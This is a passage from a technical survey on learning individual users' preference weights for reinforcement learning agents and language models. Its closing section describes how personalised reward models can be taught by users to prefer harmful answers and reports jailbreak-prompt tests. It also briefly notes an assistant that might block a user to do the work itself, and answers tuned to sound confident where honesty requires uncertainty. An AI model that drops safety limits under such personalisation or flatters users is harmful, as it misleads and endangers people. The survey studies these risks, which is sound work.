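Zero-shot methods normally receive rewards as a dataset prepared in advance. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) point out that nobody can prepare such a dataset when the reward comes from a user's feedback or changing electricity prices. The agent has to act to see rewards and choose where to explore.

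Their agent updates its estimate ẑ of the task vector at every step, using least squares with a small penalty on large weights. It then picks the task vector z that maximises

ψ(s, z) · ẑ + √β × uncertainty(ψ(s, z))

and takes the next action of the frozen policy for z. The first term is the return that the agent expects. The second is a bonus for policies that visit features it has seen little of, and β sets the size of the bonus.

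We can work out the bonus for the three plans by treating each plan as a single step and setting the penalty strength to 1. The uncertainty starts at 10 for A and 9.2 for B and C. After the agent tries A once, it falls to 1.0 for A, 6.0 for B and 9.0 for C. An agent designed only to learn would try C next, because C depends mostly on the objective that A gave no information about.

Bagot and colleagues tested the method on a 9 × 9 grid with nine features and noisy rewards. Over ten random tasks, the agent could follow the optimal policy after about 100–150 steps, compared with the 81 labelled states needed for a complete dataset. But they had tuned β to fall to zero by step 150, so the timing partly reflects that choice. The true rewards were also exact weighted sums of the features. Bagot and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the features do not capture the reward or if the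 frozen model never learned a good policy for it.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to adapt to new tasks. The agent practises on many tasks, with several episodes on each, and is scored across all the episodes, so it learns to use the early ones to identify the task. *Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control* (2021) explains that knowledge can transfer in this way only if the tasks share some structure. The VariBAD algorithm (2020) trains one network to keep a running belief about the current task and another to act on that belief.

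Hidden weights fit this scheme well. The designer can draw weights at random, as the 2019 training loop does, but show the agent only the scalar rewards. Suppose the agent has ten episodes with each user, there is no noise, and users are uniformly distributed. The best strategy is to start with B, which has the highest average value and still reveals w, and then switch to the user's best plan. This earns about 74.6 points on average, against 65 for always choosing B. A meta-trained agent could learn this strategy from practice, without having the linearity of returns in w built in. However, what it learns depends on the users it trained on, so it may adapt poorly to a user who is unlike any of them. The 2019 search does not depend on training users in this way, but it also does not improve with practice.

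### Who supplies the reward

In both hidden-weights tests, the environment calculated the scalar reward from the true weights. No such calculation is available when the preferences belong to a person. Yang and colleagues did not test hidden weights on the hotline, where the agent received each caller's weights directly.

In the standard set-up of their hotline example, the caller reports only whether the call succeeded and the designer handles everything else, so the caller's weights never enter the signal. An agent with only that report would learn to maximise success for everybody. With the invented figures from the beginning, it would always choose the thorough assistant over the brisk one, even for a caller who puts 80% of the weight on brevity and would score the thorough assistant at −5.8 and the brisk one at −1.2.

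The caller could instead rate each call as a whole. A rating might reflect the caller's true trade-off, but its units are unknown. Suppose a user's ratings are their utility multiplied by an unknown number c. Plan B then gets a rating of c(6 + w), and a rating of 6.5 no longer determines w, so the agent has to try a second plan. If A gets a rating of 5, then 10cw = 5, and the two ratings together give c = 1 and w = 0.5. If the ratings also include an unknown added constant, the agent has to try all three plans, two of which are worse for the user. An agent that only searches for the highest rating avoids this problem, because changing the units does not change which plan is rated highest. But it learns only which plan is best, which a demonstration would also have shown.

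Ratings also take effort. A regular customer may tolerate rating 15 calls, but probably not 100, and a method that needs a reward at every step requires far more. Inferring weights from rewards alone is therefore most practical when the reward can be measured without a person rating it. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes several goods and sells them at changing prices. Its profit is a scalar reward with the prices as weights.

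## Finding the weights from demonstrations, questions or a user's actions

When nobody can supply a reward that reflects the user's weights, the agent has to learn them from the user in another way. The user can demonstrate the task, answer questions about possible results, or start work while the agent watches. An agent can train for every weighting first and use any of this evidence afterwards, although the 2019 contrast makes learning from demonstrations and training for every weighting sound like alternatives.

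### Reading the weights off a demonstration

People find it hard to state weights as numbers. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a portfolio manager who cares more about profit than about risk but can't say whether that means a weight of 0.7 or 0.8. Their method, dynamic weight-based preference inference, lets people demonstrate their preferences instead. Preparing the method takes three steps.

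1. Train an agent for every weighting.
2. Let the agent play many episodes under different weights, and store each episode's total on every objective together with the weights that produced it. Add some flawed episodes, because real demonstrators make mistakes.
3. Train a second, small network to predict the weights from the totals.

When a user demonstrates the task, the system adds up the rewards on each objective and feeds the totals to the second network, which returns the weights in under a second.

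The second network minimises squared error, so with enough training it returns the average of all the weights that lead to the same totals. If training weights are spread evenly, it returns 25/48 for plan B, which is also the posterior mean a Bayesian learner would compute. When demonstrations are optimal, this average also favours B, because the weights that favour B form an unbroken interval.

The first test was a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which each of ten treasures is best for a known range of weights. Some ranges are tiny, such as 0.06 to 0.07, while one treasure is best for every weight from 0.51 up. The method found the right range for all ten, even when the demonstrator wasted a step or two.

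Lu and colleagues compared it with two methods derived from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Both pick some weights, train an agent for them from scratch, compare its totals with the demonstrator's, and pick again. The projection method picks weights at random, while the multiplicative-weights method raises the weight on any objective where the agent did worse than the demonstrator. Each found the right range for eight or nine of the ten treasures.

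In *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) made the flaws more realistic by having the agent sometimes take its second- or third-best action. They also used two harder domains. In Traffic, the agent collects two items near a busy road. In Item Gathering, it collects coloured items alongside another player, whom it may want to help or hinder. The error figures below compare the total rewards that the inferred and true weights produce.

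| Domain | Objectives | Time saved: projection | Time saved: multiplicative weights | Error reduction: projection | Error reduction: multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 95% | 88% | – | – |
| Traffic | 5 | 88% | 68% | 95% | 98% |
| Item Gathering | 6 | 82% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The times include training, which happens only once, so the saving should grow with each additional demonstrator. It also depends heavily on the set-up. The 2023 paper reported a saving of only about 16% in Traffic. Much of the saving probably comes from having the policies already trained, since the older methods would also be fast if they could look up a trained policy for each guess.

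The gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look. With optimal demonstrations in the 2023 tests, the multiplicative-weights method plainly failed. It put at least 98% of the weight on the number of steps in all eight Traffic and Item Gathering cases, perhaps because step counts are much larger than the other totals. The new method also had trouble, inferring almost the same weights for cooperative, fair and generous players. It put 7–9% on red items each time, although the cooperative player's true weight on them was 30%.

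Every demonstrator in these tests was a trained agent of the same kind that had produced the training data, so the demonstrations had the same kinds of flaws as that data. In the 2024 tests, each inference also used the average of 100 demonstrations, far more than most people would give. Lu and colleagues leave human demonstrators to future work. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Residential Energy Management* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) applies the method to household energy use, where customers trade cost against comfort.

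Preferences outside the training range are a serious problem because the second network always returns some weights, even when no weights are correct. Suppose a user demonstrates plan K from earlier, with return (8, 3), which is not the best plan for any weighting. Whatever weights the network returns, the agent will carry out A, B or C, and nothing in the output will show that the user wanted something else.

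*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) describes a more direct method, which searches for the weights that would make an already trained policy most likely to take the demonstrated actions. If the demonstration were very improbable even with the best weights, that would suggest to a designer that something was missing. The system can also infer weights from comparisons between recorded runs or from instructions in ordinary language. It still assumes that preferences are linear and do not change.

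The combination is older than the 2019 paper. According to Lu and colleagues, Barrett and Narayanan published a method in 2008 that learns all the optimal policies, then observes someone's actions and keeps only the weights consistent with each action. *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that even designers who set weights by hand typically learn to choose them by watching many good demonstrations.

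### Asking the user to rank results

In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) also have the system prepare before it meets the user. In the planning phase, the system computes a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible user. In the selection phase, it asks questions to find the one this user likes best. It only asks about results it can deliver, such as whether the user would rather have (7, 6) or (2, 9), because other questions could waste time and raise false hopes.

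The system models the user's utility with a Gaussian process, which assigns a bell curve to the utility of every possible return. When the user prefers one return to another, the curves for both returns and for similar ones shift. The model allows for mistakes by adding random noise to the utilities that the user compares. The system then asks about the return with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far.

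This model assumes that more of each objective is better, but not that utility is linear. In simulations, starting from a linear guess with equal weights helped at first but hindered later, so the system drops the guess after a few questions.

This flexibility matters when a user prefers plan K to both A and B. If the user's preferences were linear, the first answer would require a weight below 0.6 and the second a weight above 0.75. A learner that assumes linear preferences would therefore have to treat one of the answers as a mistake, whereas the Gaussian process can fit both. But if the planning phase kept only plans that are best for some weighting, the user will never be asked about K, though they may be asked about a mixture that does as well on average.

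Zintgraf and colleagues compared several kinds of question. In a pairwise question, the user compares the current favourite with a new option. In ranking, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list. In clustering, the user picks a favourite and sorts the rest into groups. In tests with simulated users and five objectives, ranking generally led to the best choices and pairwise questions to the worst.

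The advantage of ranking did not appear in a study with people. Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants read a description of someone's tastes and answered on that person's behalf, comparing job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. They spent one minute on each kind of question, answering about 15 pairwise questions or 8–10 ranking or clustering questions in that time. All three kinds led to similar utility. Participants liked ranking best and clustering least, although they more often felt that the system understood them when it asked pairwise questions. The descriptions let the researchers measure utility, but they also meant that participants were not expressing their own tastes.

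In the second trial, two experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own preferences to choose traffic control settings for one of its busiest areas, with 11 objectives based on delays and queues. Of the 256 settings tested in a simulator, 75 were not dominated by any other. The experts were satisfied after 22 and 20 pairwise questions, or 8 and 12 ranking questions. Because the simulator results were already available, the system never had to compute a new policy between questions.

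Both experts preferred ranking, and they arrived at the same setting with it. They arrived at different settings with pairwise questions, so at least one expert's choice changed with the type of question. We can't tell which choice was better because nobody knows the experts' true utilities.

### When a user declines to choose

Forcing a user to rank two options, such as a faster drive and a safer one, can hide a conflict between objectives. Drago and colleagues let people answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. Ordinary methods often discard "incomparable" answers as noise.

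Their model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If the first option leads the second by δ₁, …, δ_d on the d objectives, the scores are

- first better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: β + γ√d × (standard deviation of the δ's)

Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and treat the plans' returns as the user's utilities on the two objectives. B is worse than A by 3 on the first objective and better by 6 on the second. The model predicts "incomparable" with probability 76%, "B is better" with 14%, "equally good" with 9% and "A is better" with 1%. If B is instead compared with a plan worth (4, 3), B is better by 3 on both objectives and the model predicts "B is better" with probability 84%.

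In this approach, the system collects a person's comparisons before training. It uses them and a set of known features to learn a vector reward, which it passes to a multi-objective method. The designer no longer has to write a reward for each objective, but the comparisons may not determine what the objectives are. With two objectives, enough varied comparisons identify them, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers, because the model uses only the sum and the spread of the differences.

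The sum of the objectives is always identifiable, so the agent can find the best policy for equal weights. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. However, the agent may find only the policies near an even balance, so a user with a more extreme preference might never see the policy they want. Drago and colleagues say their guarantees are vacuous for more than three objectives.

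Fitting the model is also difficult. The paper proves that no model that behaves sensibly for all four answers can make the fitting problem convex, so a standard search may stop at a solution that isn't the best. Its method avoids this for two objectives, but not for three.

These results are mostly theoretical, illustrated on one small grid. *LEMUR*, which learns objectives from several teachers, includes a small experiment with people, but its main tests also use scripted teachers.

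### Helping while the goal is unknown

Demonstrations and questions both take up the user's time before the agent is any help. In an assistance game, the user simply works on the task and the assistant joins in. Both players act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on parameters θ that only the user knows at first. The assistant tries to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, user's action, assistant's action; θ) ]

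where θ could be a set of weights or a complete goal. The idea goes back to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

If we fix a model of how the user acts, the assistant's problem becomes a POMDP, as in Boutilier's interview. But here the assistant learns from the user's actions, and it can start helping before it is sure of the goal.

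Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A user and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, but only the user can see the plan. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and every incorrect one loses 1, whoever makes it. The assistant can dig the foundation knowing very little about the house, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

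Assistants trained with the basic version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built none of the house, and those trained with the best variant built 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy. An untrained assistant mostly places blocks wrongly, so it learns to place hardly any. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might stop the user from building so that it could do the work itself.

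The paper's own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves.

1. The assistant plays with a simulated user on houses from a training set.
2. From the history so far, its network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the user will do next. It also suggests actions and estimates future reward.
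3. A search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions, and the assistant acts on the result.
4. The network learns from the search's choices, the rewards, the user's actions and the true plan of the house.

The simulated user has to behave like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and trained a network to imitate them. The imitator was too slow, completing 9% of a house in three minutes while people completed 25%. A model based on noisy rationality, much like the softmax model, was far too fast at 79%. Combining the imitator with a search for useful actions gave 26%, so they used this combination.

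They compared the resulting assistant with two that learned by imitation. The first predicts the user's actions and carries them out when it is confident, like a code-completion tool. The second also learned from recordings of an expert human helper. All three assistants worked with the simulated user on houses outside the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
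|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the user | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In the study with people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in four ways, in random order: alone, with the assistant that imitates an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. Participants rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. After they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it broke the others itself.

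This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from ordinary work and be useful to real people, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat other ways of training assistants. The imitation-based assistant hardly helped, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test one trained on human ratings because they found single actions in the game too difficult to judge. The participants also worked towards an assigned goal, as in the study of job offers.

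The goal in the Minecraft game stays fixed during an episode, but a user's priorities might change during a task. *Learning What Matters Now* studies hidden weights that drift with the context. Its agent uses recent experience to update a probability distribution over the current weights, then feeds the inferred weights to a policy trained to accept them. After sudden changes in simulated tasks, it performed better than agents with fixed weights. However, it infers the weights from vector returns rather than from anything a person does.

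AssistanceZero worked on new houses, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. Someone who wanted to build a giant statue would probably get much worse help, at least until they had made many corrections. Some preferences also cannot be expressed in the game. For example, a correct block earns the same point whoever places it, so the assistant has no reason to leave the roof to a user who wants to build it.

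## Language models that adapt to individual users

In the Minecraft game, the designers could award a point for every correct block because they had the plan of the house. Nobody has such a plan for a good answer to an open-ended question, so chatbot developers usually learn a reward from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward function to these choices and train the language model to write answers that score highly.

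### One reward for everybody

The usual model of the choices, which goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry (1952), is the softmax model with two options and β = 1. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95% of the time. Fitting the reward means finding the values of r that make the recorded choices most probable.

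The formula uses the same r for everyone, so it allows for mistakes but not for disagreement between people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a single reward fitted to such data ranks the options by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over the other options.

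Suppose that 60% of users have w = 0.9 in the three-plan example and 40% have w = 0.1, and that everyone compares every pair of plans without mistakes. The majority ranks the plans A, B, C (worth 9, 6.9 and 2.7 to them) and the minority ranks them C, B, A (worth 8.3, 6.1 and 1). A therefore wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 40%. The fitted rewards are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, so the system gives everyone A. A is worth 5.8 on average but only 1 to the minority, whereas B would be worth 6.58 on average and at least 6.1 to everyone. The comparisons record which plan won but not by how much. The fitted rewards are also so close together that users seem almost indifferent, although every user has a strong preference.

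The minority could do better by lying. If its members claimed to prefer B to C, B would win 70% of its comparisons and the system would choose B, which is worth 6.1 to them instead of 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives people this incentive. They also describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

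### Learning the base rewards and the weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, give each user a separate reward without training a separate model. Their method, PReF, assumes that every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base rewards:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

P(user u prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(w_u · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)])

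Here φ(x, y) is a list of base rewards, typically six or eight, and w_u is the user's list of weights (λ in the paper). The base rewards form a vector reward, and the entries of w_u are preference weights, except that they can be negative and need not sum to 1. Suppose there are two base rewards, brevity and formality, and the first answer scores 2 points higher on brevity than the second and 1 point lower on formality. A user with weights (1, 0.5) prefers the first answer with probability 0.82, and a user with weights (−1, 0.5), who likes long answers, prefers it with probability 0.08.

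The system learns the base rewards from a table of choices with one row per user and one column per pair of answers, so nobody has to write them. It first approximates the table as the product of two much smaller tables, one holding the users' weights and the other the base scores of each pair. It then trains a neural network to predict the scores from the text, and adjusts the network and the users' weights together to make the choices as probable as possible. A penalty on large weights keeps the training stable.

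The choices do not determine the base rewards. Brevity (b) and formality (f) with weights w₁ and w₂ give exactly the same predictions as b + f and b − f with weights (w₁ + w₂)/2 and (w₁ − w₂)/2. A single learned weight may therefore have no meaning that anyone could explain to the user.

When a new user arrives, the base rewards stay fixed and the system only has to find the weights, which it does through preference elicitation.

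1. The system shows the user a prompt with two answers, and the user picks one.
2. It fits the weights to all the user's choices so far. With φ fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution.
3. It looks for the pair of answers whose outcome is most uncertain given what it knows about the weights, and goes back to step 1.

To measure uncertainty, let d be the difference between two answers' base rewards. The system picks the pair with the largest value of

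√(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + ρI

The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, p is the predicted probability of choosing the first answer, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. If the earlier pairs differed mainly in length, H is already large in that direction, so the next pair will differ in something else. This rule is designed for estimating the weights themselves. The prenatal system assigned value to a question only if the answer could change its recommendation, which makes more sense when there are few possible decisions. A chatbot will receive many unforeseeable prompts, so a general estimate of the weights is probably more useful.

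Finally, the system uses the weights to adjust the output without retraining the language model. It can generate many answers and return the one with the highest w · φ, or it can steer an open model during generation. Either method serves the same purpose as a preference-conditioned policy but requires extra computation for every answer.

### Fifteen answers from each volunteer

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested PReF on simulated users. They defined seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour, and gave each user preferences on two of them, which makes 84 possible users. GPT-4o made the users' choices. PReF needed 15 answers when it chose questions by uncertainty, and more than 40 to reach the same accuracy with random questions. A reward model trained only on one user's choices needed over 500.

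They also ran a study with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a revision of it that PReF had selected for that volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some preferred them almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the base rewards, which were learned from seven attributes, did not cover what those volunteers cared about.

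This is a decent result for 15 answers, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation, because the study did not include revisions chosen for the average user. If most of the volunteers liked a more confident style, for example, a single revision for everybody might have won nearly as often.

### Other ways to represent a user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, had already replaced the weighted sum with a more flexible learned reward function. In VPL, one network takes a few of a user's choices and outputs a bell curve over a hidden code z. A second network computes the reward r(s, z) from the situation s and the code z. For simulated robots, they then trained a policy that takes z as an input, drawing codes at random during training and inferring the user's code afterwards.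 This closely resembles the learning and adaptation phases of the 2019 method, but with a learned code in place of weights on known objectives.

Comparisons do not fix the scale of a reward, so rewards were much larger for some codes than for others, which disrupted policy training. Poddar and colleagues solved this by replacing each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others. This is again a Borda count, but for one user at a time. In the robot tasks, choosing the most informative comparisons halved the number of questions.

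"Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning" simulated two users of a language model, one who wants helpful answers and one who wants honest ones, and focused on pairs of answers where the two disagree. An ordinary reward model correctly predicted which answer a user preferred 50% of the time, while variational preference learning (VPL) did so 75% of the time. With four simulated users, the figures were 53% and 61%.

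*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum as PReF but requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. One base reward for brevity therefore can't represent both a user who likes short answers and one who likes long ones, so the model needs a second base reward for length. Bose and colleagues also point to earlier work that trains one language model per base reward and combines the models for any weighting, which avoids training a separate model for each weighting.

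A weighted sum is not essential either. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, treat every recorded comparison as an objective of its own. Their method, POPL, keeps a pool of candidate reward functions or policies and repeatedly selects from it:

1. Put the comparisons in random order.
2. Discard every candidate that gets the first comparison wrong, then every remaining candidate that gets the second wrong, and so on. If all the remaining candidates fail a comparison, skip it.
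3. Keep the survivor, then repeat with a new order until the pool is full.
4. Add small random changes to the pool and start again.

Suppose one person preferred A to C and another preferred C to A. When the first comparison comes up before the second, only candidates that favour A survive, and the second is skipped because none of them can satisfy it. In other rounds the order is reversed, so the pool keeps candidates of both kinds instead of converging on a compromise. POPL doesn't need to know who made which choice. A few comparisons from a new user or group are then used to pick the candidate that suits them. In a small grid world where half the people wanted the agent to use the top door and half the bottom one, POPL found a policy for each group, while a method that trained many policies in the ordinary way served only one group.

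Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, calculate how many comparisons learning a vector reward requires. They use the Bradley–Terry formula with w · V as the reward, where V is a vector return with d entries. If the compared returns differ in all d directions, the number of comparisons that suffices for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is of the order of

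d log(1/δ) / ε²

They also argue that any method needs at least about d/ε² comparisons, so doubling the number of objectives doubles the comparisons needed, and halving the error quadruples them. The work has no experiments, and its argument covers less than its title suggests. It fits the weights by logistic regression on the differences between vector returns, which requires knowing those returns. The bound therefore applies to finding a new user's weights, not to learning the objectives, which comparisons alone cannot fully determine.

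### Real users and simulated ones

Nearly all the large gains from these methods come from simulated users whose preferences fit the model of preferences that the methods assume. PersonalLLM, a popular test, builds each user as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models. PRISM contains the choices of 1,500 real people from 75 countries, but Shenfeld and colleagues could not use them directly because different people had rated different answers. They had a language model play the PRISM participants instead.

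In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on the same small language model and tested how often each predicted new users' choices. The table also includes PAL, which represents a user as a point and scores answers by how close they are to that point, and the researchers' own method, VRF. The Reddit column uses paid workers' ratings of summaries.

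| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated, very diverse) | Reddit summaries (real) | PRISM (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

PReF predicted 94.4% of choices on PersonalLLM for users in its training data but only 81.1% for new ones. With real people, the best personalised method beat the single reward by only 1.4 to 2 percentage points.

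Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, examined where such gains come from. They split each user's weights into an average shared by everyone and a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

On Community Alignment, a large collection of real people's choices, the full model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the reward model it started from. Setting every user's personal deviation δ_u to zero changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the gain came from a better reward for everybody. Even users with at least 250 recorded comparisons gained nothing from their own weights. The result on PRISM was the same.

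The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On 60 simulated users with opposing tastes, a single shared reward was right 52% of the time, while personal rewards were right 91% of the time. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that they could have missed preferences that are weaker or take a different form.

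Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe was 71% accurate for new PRISM users, against 61% for a single reward. According to Eldagla and colleagues, Bose and colleagues later confirmed privately that a bug in the released data preparation had affected these figures. In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe was 99.5% accurate on its training data but only 61% accurate on new data, about 3 points below the original reward model.

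People may still want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. On average, a user's ranking had a correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking. But a second way of computing the rankings gave 0.43, so much of the apparent disagreement may be noise from estimating a ranking from one person's votes.

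Tests of stronger language models are also hard to interpret. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's criteria with one that avoids them. Gemini 3 Flash did best, picking the right answer in up to 75.9% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 74%. However, the main test gave the models no information about the user, so they had to rely on what most people want and on small differences in quality. Human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.9 or more. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these models adapt to a person they know something about.

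### Tastes that the base rewards miss

Base rewards learned from data can include things a designer would forget, such as the politeness missing from the restaurant hotline. But they can capture a taste only if earlier users disagreed about it in the recorded pairs. Each additional base reward also adds another weight to estimate, and with 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six.

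Another option is to describe the user in words. *P-GenRM* (2026) presents a reward model that turns a user's history into a written persona and a list of criteria, then judges answers against them. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on personalised reward benchmarks. A written criterion can express an unusual wish that no base reward covers, and the user can read and correct it. However, this approach lacks the guarantees of logistic regression, and the model may fill gaps in the history with stereotypes.

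### When a few answers mislead

A user's fifteen answers about essays may not help predict how that person wants driving directions. Even for similar prompts, relying on a short record of answers can make predictions worse. Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting new users' weights to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than giving everyone the average weights. More data removed this loss, but personalised weights still did not improve on the average.

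One method, VRF, accounts for uncertainty about a user's preferences by representing each user as a bell curve, which is wide if the user has given few answers or contradictory ones. During training, it gives less influence to choices whose predicted reward is uncertain. On PRISM, this reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Once the language model has read a new user's choices, VRF estimates the user's weights in less than a millisecond, compared with about a tenth of a second for LoRe or PReF.

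A good prior helps too, as it did in the prenatal study. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from complete profiles of earlier users which preferences go together, so it can predict preferences it never asked about. Its predictions matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, while a system trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions reached 68.5% and needed at least 2.5 times as many interactions.

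If there are no earlier users, a language model can supply the prior. In tests on seven datasets, *Agentic-Priors* (2026) found this prior about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. Most of its value came from knowledge of the task rather than the individual. It is therefore a sensible starting point but doesn't replace asking the user questions.

### Preferences against interests and safety limits

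A method that predicts choices perfectly can still serve a user badly. One of Shenfeld and colleagues' seven attributes is confidence, so a user who tends to pick confident answers will get more of them, even to questions where the honest answer is uncertain. A win rate can't reveal this problem because it counts only which answer the user preferred. That would require another measure, such as whether the answers were correct or whether the user was still satisfied a month later.

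Adapting to a user can also weaken safety limits. If one base reward measures caution about harmful requests and its weight can be negative, a user can teach the system to prefer harmful answers by choosing them. LoRe's non-negative weights don't prevent this, since one of its learned base rewards could favour such answers.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured the conflict with comparisons from two groups of raters, one asked to prefer helpful answers and the other harmless ones. They tested how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher when the prompt was a "jailbreak", one designed to get round a model's safety training. They tested two versions of distributional preference learning (DPL), Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. The table shows the categorical version, which divides that range into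 bins. In the "cautious" rows, each answer is scored by the low end of its range, so an answer that some raters would strongly reject scores badly.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| POPL, average | 17.6% | 66.1% |
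| POPL, cautious | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Categorical DPL, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rule more than halved DPL's failure rate without reducing helpfulness, but the rate was still over three times that of the model trained only on harmlessness. The rule also treats all users alike. This is appropriate for requests for dangerous instructions, where other people's objections should count, but if half the raters hate jokes, the rule would also withhold jokes from the half who like them. A developer who wants both personalisation and safety limits therefore has to decide which preferences each user may set, and cannot infer this from the comparisons.
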